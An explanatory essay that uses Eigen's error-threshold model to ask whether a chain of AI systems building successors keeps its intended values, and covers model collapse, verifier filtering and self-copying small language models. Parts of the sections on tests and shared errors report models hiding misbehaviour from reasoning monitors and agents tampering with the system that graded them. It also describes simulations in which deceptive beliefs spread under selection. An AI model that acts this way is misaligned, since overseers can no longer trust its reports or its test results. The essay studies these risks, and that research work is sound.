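Longer genomes need more accurate copying, so the worry is greater if human values are complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argues that they are. In *Value is Fragile* he claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the dislike of repetition. It might replay a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would remove almost all of the future's worth, though not that every omission would.

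He attributes this complexity to evolution. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of genetic fitness, although natural selection had favoured nothing else. People instead have many desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, and they now value the objects of those desires for their own sake. An AI system that had lost one of these values would have no particular reason to develop it again, so in Eigen's terms, back mutation would be rare.

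Yudkowsky also tried to calculate how much information natural selection can protect from copying errors. His 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which is about genomes, not AI, starts from the rule "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, each new harmful mutation must eventually lead to one death or one failure to reproduce. He assumed that selection in mammals removes about half of each generation and that copying gets one letter in 100 million wrong, and concluded that selection can maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. Eigen's formula gives a similar limit, 69 million letters, for a master that reproduces twice as fast as its mutants.

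Yudkowsky first tested the calculation with a simulation of a sexually reproducing population, and the results did not match. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the maximum amount of information grew with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate would quadruple the maximum. Yudkowsky added both results to the essay and withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, but kept the general idea of a limit.

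One death can remove many mutations, so it was a mistake to assume that it removes only one. Sexual reproduction mixes genomes, so some offspring inherit many more harmful mutations than others. If the average is N harmful mutations per genome, individuals typically differ from it by about √N. Removing the worse half of the population therefore lowers the average by roughly √N, and the population can tolerate that many new mutations per genome in each generation. If N can be a fixed fraction of the genome length L, then setting uL ≈ √N gives a maximum length proportional to 1/u². By this rule, all three billion letters of the human genome could be meaningful.

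When a single AI system builds each successor, no such mixing occurs, so Eigen's stricter limit is the better comparison. Developers who combined parts of several systems might preserve more information.

### Eigen's terms applied to AI values

No substantial published work seems to apply Eigen's threshold to the values of AI systems. The post *the singularity has an eigen limit* applies it to self-improving AI systems, but concedes that Eigen's formula does not carry over to neural networks. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post as the work of a language model. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes a threshold for self-improving AI, but derives it from John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. The comparison here is therefore an analogy with no established theory behind it.

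| Eigen's model | Chain of AI systems |
|---|---|
| Master sequence | A system with all the intended values |
| Genome length L | Number of separate components in those values |
| Error rate u | Chance of losing a given component in one generation |
| Copying fidelity Q | Chance that a faithful system's successor is also faithful |
| Selective advantage σ | Advantage of faithful systems in whatever decides which systems get successors |

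With 1,000 components and an error rate of 0.001, a successor loses one component on average, and Q is about 0.37, so faithful systems persist only if σ is greater than 2.7. The same error rate would allow about 2,300 components if σ were 10, but only about 95 if σ were 1.1. If σ is 1 or less, faithful systems can't persist at any error rate above zero.

Clark's calculation uses Q^t, the formula for a chain of copies without selection, and so does not include σ. Without selection, a better alignment technique only delays the loss. For example, a line reaches a 50% chance of having failed after about 690 generations at a failure rate of 0.1%, and after about 6,900 at 0.01%.

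How people distribute money, computing power and other support determines whether selection favours faithful systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI system can either perform a service for humans, which uses a fraction c of its resources, or spend everything on its own replication. Humans support a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. If s is one half, selection does not favour helpful behaviour, even if humans prosper from it and have more to give, because selfish systems get just as much support and spend all of their resources on replication.

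Suppose that the support consists of a reward worth a fraction B of a system's normal income. When nothing goes wrong, the advantage of a helpful system is

σ = (1 − c + sB) / (1 + (1 − s)B).

With a cost of 10%, a reward of 50% and humans who judge correctly 80% of the time, σ is only 1.18, which would protect 167 components at an error rate of 0.001. Protecting 1,000 components at that error rate would require a reward of about 180% of a system's normal income, even if humans never misjudged a system.

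Lo and Zhao also show how selection can favour helpful behaviour without rewards. Systems of the same lineage share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all. If humans are more likely to restore helpful systems, helping works as insurance. But this incentive is weak when failures are rare. If failures happen in 2% of generations and helping costs 10%, selection favours helping at most 20% of the time, and no helping at all unless humans target their support with more than 86% accuracy. Systems that can restore themselves have even less incentive to help.

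An unfaithful system could also be cheaper or more useful to its customers, which would make σ less than 1. At Clark's failure rate of 0.1%, a 10% disadvantage would reduce faithful systems' share of a large population to 36% after 50 generations, compared with 95% without the disadvantage.

### One line and many lines

In the next example, a faithful builder produces faithful systems 90% of the time and an unfaithful builder never does. Each new system takes a test, which all faithful systems and 10% of unfaithful ones pass.

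In a single line, the builder keeps trying until a candidate passes. Out of 100 candidates from a faithful builder, 90 are faithful and pass, and one of the ten unfaithful ones also passes. The chance that the chosen successor is faithful is 90/91, or 98.9%, and the chance that the line is still faithful after 50 generations is 58%. Without the test, it would be 0.5%. But once an unfaithful system has passed, the test can't restore the line, because all later candidates are unfaithful and the builder keeps trying until one of them passes.

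In a large population, a system from another builder replaces any system that fails the test. The test then gives faithful systems an advantage of σ = 10, and with Q = 0.9 Eigen's simple formula predicts that 89% of new systems will be faithful. Among those that pass the test, the faithful share stays at 99% indefinitely. If an accident reduced that share to 1%, it would recover to 97% after four generations.

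| Unfaithful systems that pass | σ | Single line still faithful after 50 generations | Long-run faithful share of a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 58% | 99% |
| 50% | 2 | 7% | 89% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.4% | 56% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5% | 0 |

The population reaches its threshold, σQ = 1, when the test passes 90% of unfaithful systems. A test that passes 80% of them would keep faithful systems in the majority in a large population, though it would be nearly useless for a single line.

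The population need not be very large. Suppose it has only a few places, and the developers fill each one at random from all the candidates that have passed the test, regardless of which system built them. If the test passes 10% of unfaithful systems, a single place stays faithful for 91 generations on average. With two places, the last faithful system disappears after about 2,300 generations on average, and with three, after about 62,000. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) describes the same pattern in Eigen's model, where the expected time until a finite population loses its master sequence grows by several orders of magnitude once the error rate is below the threshold.

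These figures hold only if other lines replace those that fail. A developer whose candidate fails a safety test will normally fix it or train another one, not hand its customers and computers to a competitor. If five developers each keep to their own line, the chance that at least one line is still faithful is 99% after 50 generations but only 2% after 500. Separate lines delay the loss, as a lower error rate does. Customers and investors can select between lines by moving from one developer to another, but this preserves the intended values only if those values influence their choice.

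### Whether values have separate parts

The number of components, L, is the least certain quantity in the comparison. Nobody has counted the components of human values, and a neural network does not store them at separate sites the way a genome stores its letters.

There is some evidence that an AI system's values change together. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which further training on maliciously written code made models misbehave in many other ways. If components fail together, the same average loss affects fewer successors. In the example with 1,000 components, suppose the average loss is still one per generation but components always disappear ten at a time. About 90% of successors would then lose nothing, so σ would only have to exceed 1.1 instead of 2.7, but each failure would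 be more serious.

Yudkowsky's argument also leaves open how many components are essential. If 50 of the 1,000 are essential, a successor keeps all of them 95% of the time, and faithful systems need only a 5% advantage.

But a component can be essential to people without affecting which systems get successors, and in Eigen's model selection preserves only what affects reproduction. Boredom may be indispensable for a good future, but if a system without it passes the same tests and earns as much money, selection won't preserve it. Selection may also favour a component too weakly to preserve it reliably. Suppose that a system with all 1,000 components has a tenfold advantage over one with none, and that each component contributes equally. At an error rate of 0.001, each component would survive in only about 57% of systems, and practically no system would have all of them. There would be no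 sudden collapse, because this is the landscape on which each mistake slightly reduces fitness.

### Errors that repair themselves

Clark's calculation assumes that a lost value stays lost. Some writers on alignment expect that small errors, at least, will be corrected. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that a sufficiently capable system whose goals are close enough to the right ones will converge on them, because it has good intentions and can work out, or be persuaded, that it needs to correct itself. A "basin of attraction" is the set of starting points from which this happens, like the slopes from which water flows into a lake.

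Even a modest tendency to repair losses would change the outcome. If each generation loses an intact component with probability 0.001 and restores a lost one with probability 0.01, the share of intact components settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, however long the chain. Without repair, the share would fall towards zero. Unbiased random changes would hardly ever restore a lost component, so the argument holds only if the systems deliberately look for their own errors.

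It also requires them to know in which direction the right values lie, and a system that no longer cares about something may see no error to correct. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises a related doubt about corrigible AI, which accepts correction from a human overseer. The overseer's own values may be distorted, for instance by persuasive messages from an AI. Concluding that the arrangement is safe seems to require assuming that the human and the AI together would still converge on the human's real values.

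Measurements of current models show changes in both directions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares how often harmful requests succeeded on older and newer releases from four model families. The rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, which were still the safest, and fell by 7% for Pixtral models and 5% for Qwen models. One-way decay would have raised the rate in all four families. This is weak evidence about a chain without people, however, because human developers directed these changes and could respond to problems that users reported. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) replaces random mutation with design by the AI systems themselves.

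### Whether the test measures values

The population in the example stays 99% faithful because unfaithful systems have an independent 10% chance of passing the test in each generation. With a fixed test, these chances are unlikely to be independent. If the test misses a flaw in one generation, it will probably miss the same flaw in the next.

Suppose instead that each new system has a 9% chance of acquiring a flaw that the test always catches and a 1% chance of acquiring one that it never catches, and that successors inherit these hidden flaws. The test still passes one in ten of the unfaithful systems that come from faithful builders. But lines with a hidden flaw now pass as often as faithful ones, so σ between these two groups is 1. The faithful share of the population falls by 1.1% per generation and reaches 58% after 50 generations, so the large population now does no better than the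 single line. The outcome therefore depends both on how often the test catches unfaithful systems and on whether the successors of those it misses inherit whatever made it miss them.

Eicher simulated a similar problem with populations of models that each hold a set of beliefs. Each belief has one number for its effect on the test score and another for its true value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. In the simplest version, when score and value were unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% at the start to 35%. When they matched perfectly, no belief could be deceptive, so the share stayed at zero. The final test scores were nearly the same in both cases, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told the two populations apart.

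Stronger selection made these populations settle faster but had little effect on where they settled. Even at a correlation of 0.8 between score and value, some deceptive beliefs could take over the whole population. In another version, deceptive beliefs had the same average effect on the score as good ones, and selection mainly eliminated harmless beliefs that scored poorly. Deceptive beliefs then grew from 10% to 32%. When Eicher added mutation, deception fell significantly only if the evaluator improved over time and the test questions also changed. The beliefs are random numbers, so the simulation can't predict how much deception to expect in real models, but it shows that good average agreement between a test and what people care about may not be enough to prevent deception.

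*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. Tests can measure an AI's values poorly because, according to the paper, nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. The assessors would have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the network, and judge how well these predict behaviour in real use. Most sciences correct such judgements by trial and error, but here a trial could mean deploying a dangerous system.

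Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval is enough to cause trouble, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are likely to miss. In the example, this turns visible flaws into hidden ones.

Some systems have also worked against their tests. Lo and Zhao recount that when developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. If unfaithful systems are better at this than faithful ones, they may pass the test more often, which would put σ below 1.

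The test may change too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls a change in the standards of judgement "evaluator drift". It warns that an evaluator's blind spots may grow if developers revise it using outputs it selected earlier. Eicher's changing tests helped because they targeted what earlier tests had missed.

### Errors that many systems share

A large population protects its master sequence because mutations occur at different sites on different strands. Flaws in AI systems are much less independent. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all, and a million copies give no more protection than one. Even different models may share training data, methods and assumptions, and therefore some of the same flaws.

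Suppose each generation has a 1 in 1,000 chance that all its new systems acquire the same hidden flaw. The chance that any faithful systems are left is at most 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500, however many systems there are. This is Clark's calculation applied to the failure of the whole population instead of a single line. Selection can remove errors that only some systems have, but it can't remove one that they all have unless somebody has kept an older system to return to.

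Shared errors also weaken the tests. If two tests each pass 10% of unfaithful systems and their misses are independent, only 1% pass both, which raises a single line's chance of staying faithful for 50 generations from 58% to 95%. The second test adds nothing if it misses the same flaws as the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about alignment techniques and compares seven of them against seven failure modes to see how much their weaknesses overlap.

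The problem is especially serious when AI systems assess one another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that an AI verifier trained on the same data as the system it checks is likely to accept the same plausible falsehoods. Bowkis and colleagues add that an overall assessment can be badly wrong even when each piece of evidence is correct, if people treat the pieces as independent when they rest on the same assumption. A hundred safety studies by copies of one AI agent may provide little more independent evidence than a few.

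The number of AI developers is therefore a poor guide to the size of the population. Ten developers who build on the same model and use the same test could all lose their faithful systems at once. By the earlier estimate, three lines that fail independently and compete for places would keep at least one faithful system for tens of thousands of generations.

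## AI models trained on the output of earlier models

No AI system yet builds its successor without human help, but researchers have trained chains of generative models, each on the output of the one before. A generative model learns from a collection of texts or images and produces new ones like them, so each model in the chain is an imperfect copy of its predecessor. In the simplest of these experiments nothing selects among the outputs, so information should decay as it does in Eigen's model when all sequences are equally fit. The experiments do show this decay, which researchers call model collapse.

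Each model in such a chain passes on a distribution, meaning all the possible outputs and the probability of each. The losses therefore look different from those in a population of RNA strands.

### Fitting a bell curve again and again

We start by drawing n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. We calculate the mean and variance of these n numbers, discard the numbers, and draw n new ones from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Then we repeat the process with the new numbers.

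A sample's own mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the numbers are on average slightly closer to it than to the true mean. The variance around the sample mean therefore averages only 1 − 1/n of the true variance. Each round multiplies the expected variance by this factor, and after t rounds the fraction left is

(1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 60, about 51% of the variance is left after 40 rounds. With n = 6,000, less than 1% is lost after 40 rounds, but half is lost after about 4,200. A larger sample only delays the loss, as a lower error rate does in a chain of copies.

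Each sample mean differs from the previous one by chance, and the expected squared distance from the original mean grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks. After 40 rounds with n = 60, the mean is typically 0.7 standard deviations from where it started. Eventually the chain settles on a value determined by chance and produces practically the same number every time.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to correct the bias in each estimate. The expected variance then stays at 1, but only because a shrinking minority of chains have very large variances. The typical chain with n = 60 still loses about half its variance in 40 rounds. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 for any fixed sample size, even with unbiased estimates.

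### Why rare things go first

Suppose each model learns from 1,000 outputs of the previous one and reproduces their proportions exactly. An item that makes up 0.1% of the original distribution appears once in the first sample on average, but it has a 37% chance of not appearing at all and an 84% chance of vanishing by the tenth round. The chance of vanishing by then is about 18% for an item with a 1% share and negligible for one with a 10% share. A vanished item can't return, so eventually only one item is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

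The bell curve also loses its rare values first. When the variance has halved and the mean is unchanged, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean are about half as common as before, and values more than three original standard deviations away are about a hundredth as common.

Collapse through sampling is almost the reverse of an error catastrophe. Above Eigen's threshold, a population spreads out over all possible sequences, whereas repeated sampling shrinks the variety to a single item. This shrinking has no threshold, because it happens with any finite sample. It is closer to the chance loss of the best strands in a small population.

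Real models have two further sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent the distribution, and training may fail to find the best approximation the model could represent. More data won't fix either problem, and both can make the model produce things that the original distribution never contained.

### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

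Later generations trained without any of the original data lost 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. This difference may not be due only to the original data, because the models in the second setting also went through their data ten times instead of five.

Later models produced more of the text that was most probable under the first model, as the theory predicts. But they also produced text that the first model would hardly ever have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Finite samples were not the only cause of the narrowing, because the researchers had generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations, which favours common text even when the sample is large.

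In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues studied models that generate images, mainly of faces and handwritten digits. They measured quality (how realistic the images were) separately from diversity (how much of the real variety the images covered). When each model learned only from its predecessor's images, both declined noticeably within five generations. Cross-hatched patterns on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth the digits were illegible.

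Keeping the original images in the training data slowed the decline. Adding enough new real images in every generation prevented it, and the models' quality then settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model had been. The bell-curve example behaves the same way. If each of the 60 numbers has a 10% chance of coming from the true distribution, the expected variance settles at about 92% of its original value instead of falling to zero.

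Users of image models usually prefer the better-looking results, and many models have a setting that makes their output more typical. Alemohammad and colleagues found that training on output biased in these ways preserved quality but made diversity disappear faster. In their bell-curve version, each sample is drawn from a curve with only a fraction λ of the fitted variance. With λ = 0.9, the expected variance falls by half within seven rounds, however large the samples are.

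### Keeping the original data

In most of these experiments, new data replaced old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) considered this unrealistic because texts and images accumulate on the internet. The researchers trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, but the experiment treated them as real data. Each new model learned either from the latest model's stories alone or from the original collection plus everything produced since.

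They measured the loss, the logarithm of perplexity. For a model with 9 million parameters, replacing the data raised the loss from 1.82 to 2.39 in the fourth round and 2.91 in the tenth. With accumulated data, it was 1.74 in the fourth round, slightly better than at the start. The larger amount of data does not explain the difference, because the loss still rose to 2.18 when the latest model alone supplied as much text as the accumulated pool contained.

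Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with a chain of linear models, each fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data from the one before. Every round adds new noise. If data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

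| Rounds | Latest output only | Latest output only, in growing amounts | Everything accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

After 100 rounds, the original data make up only 1% of the accumulated pool, yet the error has almost stopped growing. The pool keeps the original data as a reference copy, which Eigen's model lacks, and every new model learns from that copy directly.

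The protection was weaker for one kind of image model. Its error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and glasses and other accessories became rarer in the faces it generated. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that keeping the original images only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues think the same curves level off at a fairly low error. The curves cover only about six generations, too few to show which is right.

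### How much real data is enough

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that many studies have found that keeping the original data limits the error. Developers who collect data from the internet also get new human work in every round, but they often can't tell it from synthetic material. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed this situation for bell curves in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. In their model, each new batch is an unlabelled mixture of real and synthetic samples, and all earlier batches stay in the pool.

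The estimates converge on the truth exactly when the following sum over all rounds is infinite:

Σ (share of real samples in the batch) × (batch's share of the pool).

Any constant share of real data, however small, is enough for the estimates to recover the truth. With batches of equal size, the share can also shrink like 1/ln t as the number of rounds t grows, but not like 1/√t. If it shrinks too fast, the estimates never fully recover the truth, though they don't collapse to a point either. The expected variance never falls by more than a fraction 2/n, where n is the number of original samples. For n = 60 this limit is 3.3%, whereas the expected variance falls by about half after 40 rounds when each batch replaces the last.

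But convergence can be extremely slow. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, doubling the number of rounds eventually halves the squared error in the estimated mean. When 90% is synthetic, halving that error takes 32 times as many rounds. Turgeman and Tirer therefore still see a strong case for detecting synthetic data. Their experiments with an image model were consistent with the theory.

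*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) seems to contradict them by warning that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the conflict is over what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature, including an error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to one or a few types. Others use the term whenever a model trained on synthetic data is worse than the one that produced the data. A chain whose error rises by 64% and then levels off has collapsed by the last definition but not by the first.

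A category can also keep a stable share of the output while its most typical members become rarer. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained a chain of models on pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category. Each model learned from 128 examples, some of them new real pictures and the rest from the previous model, partly with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had changed other items enough for the classifier to label them as bags, and had made the typical bags less typical.

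Zhang and colleagues also tested whether measurements of a single generation can predict the risk of such a loss after six generations. For nine of ten simple models, the predictions were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose errors changed from one generation to the next, they were off by 16 points.

### Filtering as selection

A verifier is anything that decides which outputs may become training data, such as a person, another model or a program that checks answers. It adds selection to the chain because good outputs then contribute more to later models than bad ones do.

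Suppose that a model labels examples and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved for a simple classification problem with unlimited data that a new model trained on the surviving labels becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Above this limit it learns the opposite of the truth. The condition says only that more correct than wrong labels survive the filter.

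To compare it with Eigen's condition, write Q for 1 − p, the fraction of labels that are correct, and σ for φ/ψ, the advantage that the verifier gives to correct ones. The condition becomes

σQ > 1 − Q,

whereas Eigen's is σQ > 1. The advantage required is 1/Q − 1 instead of 1/Q, so it is always exactly one less. If a fifth of the labels are correct, σ has to exceed 4 instead of 5. If 90% are correct, it has to exceed only 0.11, which means that even a verifier that favours wrong labels will do, as long as it doesn't favour them by more than nine to one.

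The formulas differ because they describe different processes. In Eigen's model, mutants survive and produce more mutants, while Feng and colleagues count only the errors of one generation. Their learner also adopts the majority label, much as an observer can recover a master sequence by taking the most common letter at each site. Without any filter (σ = 1), the learner needs only more than half of the labels to be correct, whereas Eigen's model requires perfect copying.

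Eigen's condition applies exactly if a model instead reproduces the proportions in its training data. Suppose that correct items stay correct with probability Q, wrong ones stay wrong, and the filter keeps correct items σ times as often as wrong ones. Correct items can then persist only if σQ > 1, as in the large population of AI builders that take a test. A language model roughly reproduces the proportions when it draws words at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so the comparison with Eigen's threshold holds. When it always chooses the most probable word, it follows the majority, and the resemblance is only superficial.

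Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a model that computes eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. The model was trained on 200,000 examples and came within 1% of the right answer in 20% of cases. New models trained on up to 10 million of its unfiltered answers were less accurate than the original. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers also tried verifiers that kept all the correct answers and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the original when that fraction fell to about half. Their formula allows only a quarter at an error rate of 80%, but the researchers consider the two results close.

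The verifier contributes information that the model lacks. When the model produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was within 1% of the correct answer for 60% of the matrices, but the model's top-rated candidate was right for only 19%.

In a second experiment, Meta's Llama-2 trained on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then wrote summaries of its own. A model trained on the eighth of Llama-2's summaries that most resembled the human ones was better than a model trained on all the human summaries. But when the newer Llama-3 made the selection, the resulting model was little better than one trained on a random selection, although Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2. Llama-2's own selection worked better than Llama-3's. A verifier has to recognise the mistakes a particular model makes, which is a different skill from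 doing the task well.

Both experiments cover only one round of filtering. Research on longer chains is more recent. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites other 2026 studies of repeated filtering and of how the number of verified samples should change from round to round.

Filtering preserves only what the verifier rewards. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that have little data and judge synthetic data by how closely it matches their own. The filter then removes whatever their own data lack, and diversity shrinks with each round. Similarly, a preference for good-looking images favours quality over diversity.

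### Learners with expectations

*SynthSentry* (2026) mentions research that treats model collapse as cultural evolution in a population of models. Psychologists were studying chains of human learners under the name "iterated learning" long before large language models existed. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish published a mathematical result about where such chains end up.

Every learner in their model starts with the same prior, a set of expectations about which hypotheses are likely. It sees only the data produced by the previous learner, updates its expectations by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. If the data are ambiguous enough that any hypothesis can eventually give way to any other, then as the chain of learners grows, the probability that the latest learner holds a given hypothesis approaches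 that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

For example, suppose a language can have grammar A or B, and learners initially give A a 70% probability. Each learner hears one sentence, which points to the speaker's grammar 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses B, the probability that a learner uses A is 28% after one generation, 65% after five and almost 70% after ten. If each learner hears three sentences, the probability is only 32% after five generations but still eventually approaches 70%.

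The result depends on how learners choose. If they always adopt the more probable grammar, one sentence is enough to outweigh a 70% expectation of A, and A and B end up equally common. With a 95% expectation, one sentence is never enough, so everyone uses A from the second generation on. Learners who choose this way can therefore weaken or exaggerate their shared expectations.

These chains have no selection, so they lose the original information as surely as Eigen's do. Eigen's copying errors have no preferred direction, so without selection a sequence ends up random. A learner's errors lean towards what it already expects, so those expectations replace the original information. The chain would end in random noise only if the learner considered all hypotheses equally likely. If AI systems learned their values only from their predecessors' output, the final values would therefore depend on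 what the training method makes easy to learn, not on the first system's values. The outcome could be good or bad, but it would be more predictable than random drift.

The bell-curve example lacks such expectations because it is fitted only to the numbers in its sample, so it can shrink to a single point. Neural networks have no explicit prior, but their design, training method and earlier learning influence how they fill gaps in the data. These gaps can be large. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that a model trained on its parent's samples acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that the cross-hatching on the generated faces comes from the image model's design. If so, every generation would make the same error, and the errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

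## Small language models that copy themselves

The chains of models described so far passed on what they had learned, but none of the models carried instructions for making the next one. Hintze, who works on artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, has built language models that carry such instructions. They inherit a text that copying can damage, and the text affects how accurately it is copied, as in an RNA strand that acts as its own copying enzyme. Most of the models have 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, so training a new model for every offspring takes little compute.

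### Five ways to copy a model

| What the copy inherits | Where errors enter | Cost of a copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, unchanged | Nowhere | Copying a file | Copies itself but cannot evolve |
| A text from which to train a new model | The parent writes a wrong character | Training a small model | Improves under selection |
| The weights, with a few random changes | A program changes the weights | Copying a file | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
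| A text, plus whatever the child learns from its parent's output | Wrong characters in the text, gaps in the output | Several days on one processor | Text nearly exact, knowledge partial |
| The weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the collection | One round of further training | Not tested |

In the second method, the genome is a short program. The surrounding software runs it to train a new model on the program's own text. The trained model then writes out that text one character at a time, sampling each character from the probabilities it has learned. A wrong character is a mutation, which the offspring inherits. Models that have memorised the text better make fewer mistakes, so a genome that trains its model well also lowers its own error rate.

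The simplest genome had 1,791 characters. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies. If the errors were independent, these counts imply about 0.33 errors per copy, or one wrong character in 5,400. None of the mutants could reproduce, because almost any change breaks a program. To show that mutations can be inherited, Hintze added text that the program ignores. A mutant with a damaged word in this text passed the damage to all 20 of its offspring, and one of those offspring passed it to all 20 of its own.

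### Selection for accurate copying

Selection had little to improve in such a good copier, so Hintze designed a poor one. Its genome of 2,750 characters included 48 lines of simple arithmetic that together set the model's size and how it trained. Damage to one line shifted these settings slightly instead of breaking the program. Only 5.5% of the copies were exact.

A population of 100 such models competed under a fixed computing budget. Each model used part of its budget for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. A model with the starting genome had enough budget for 24 offspring, of which only 1.3 on average were exact copies. Most of the other copies failed, so the population began close to the extinction threshold, and only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked in generations 1 to 3.

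Two mutations rescued the population by making copying more accurate. Each deleted a line break, which merged two lines of arithmetic into one that the program could not read. The first made the model slightly larger and let it train longer, and 12 of the 21 offspring of the model carrying it were exact copies. The second raised the learning rate, and the number of exact copies rose to 21 of 25. By generation 16, an average of 92% of copies were exact, and all 88 working models carried both mutations.

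If errors are independent, the average number of mistakes per copy fell from 2.9 to 0.08. With the same selective advantage, the population could have maintained a genome about 35 times as long. But Hintze had designed the arithmetic lines to make small improvements possible, and the result comes from a single population.

An earlier population had a different selection rule, which favoured genomes that trained their models with little compute, whether or not the offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

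### What a lineage keeps and what it loses

Hintze next added content to the genome and followed three single lineages. At each step, several children competed, and the best replaced the parent even if the parent was better.

One genome carried an abridged version of Ambrose Bierce's story *Moxon's Master*, which the models copied but never used. Selection favoured copying that was accurate and needed little computation. The computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the lineage lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each character to earlier ones. A model doesn't need this layer if it only has to reproduce one fixed text. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title, many words had changed, and two deletions had shortened it from 2,141 to 1,282 characters. Its meaning, measured with a language model that turns texts into numbers,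 had moved steadily away from the original.

Hintze describes this as drift, but selection probably also worked against the story, because every deleted character reduced the resources needed to make later copies, which was an advantage. Content that uses resources and contributes nothing is at a disadvantage even if nobody intends to remove it.

The genome of the second lineage contained 100 questions with their answers. Its models also trained on the questions separately, to learn to answer them as well as recite them, but answering correctly gave them no advantage. In 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines mutated, a loss of about 0.1% per step, which is coincidentally the failure rate in Clark's calculation. The final model still answered 84 of the questions, partly because most mutations were in the questions and some only misspelled a word.

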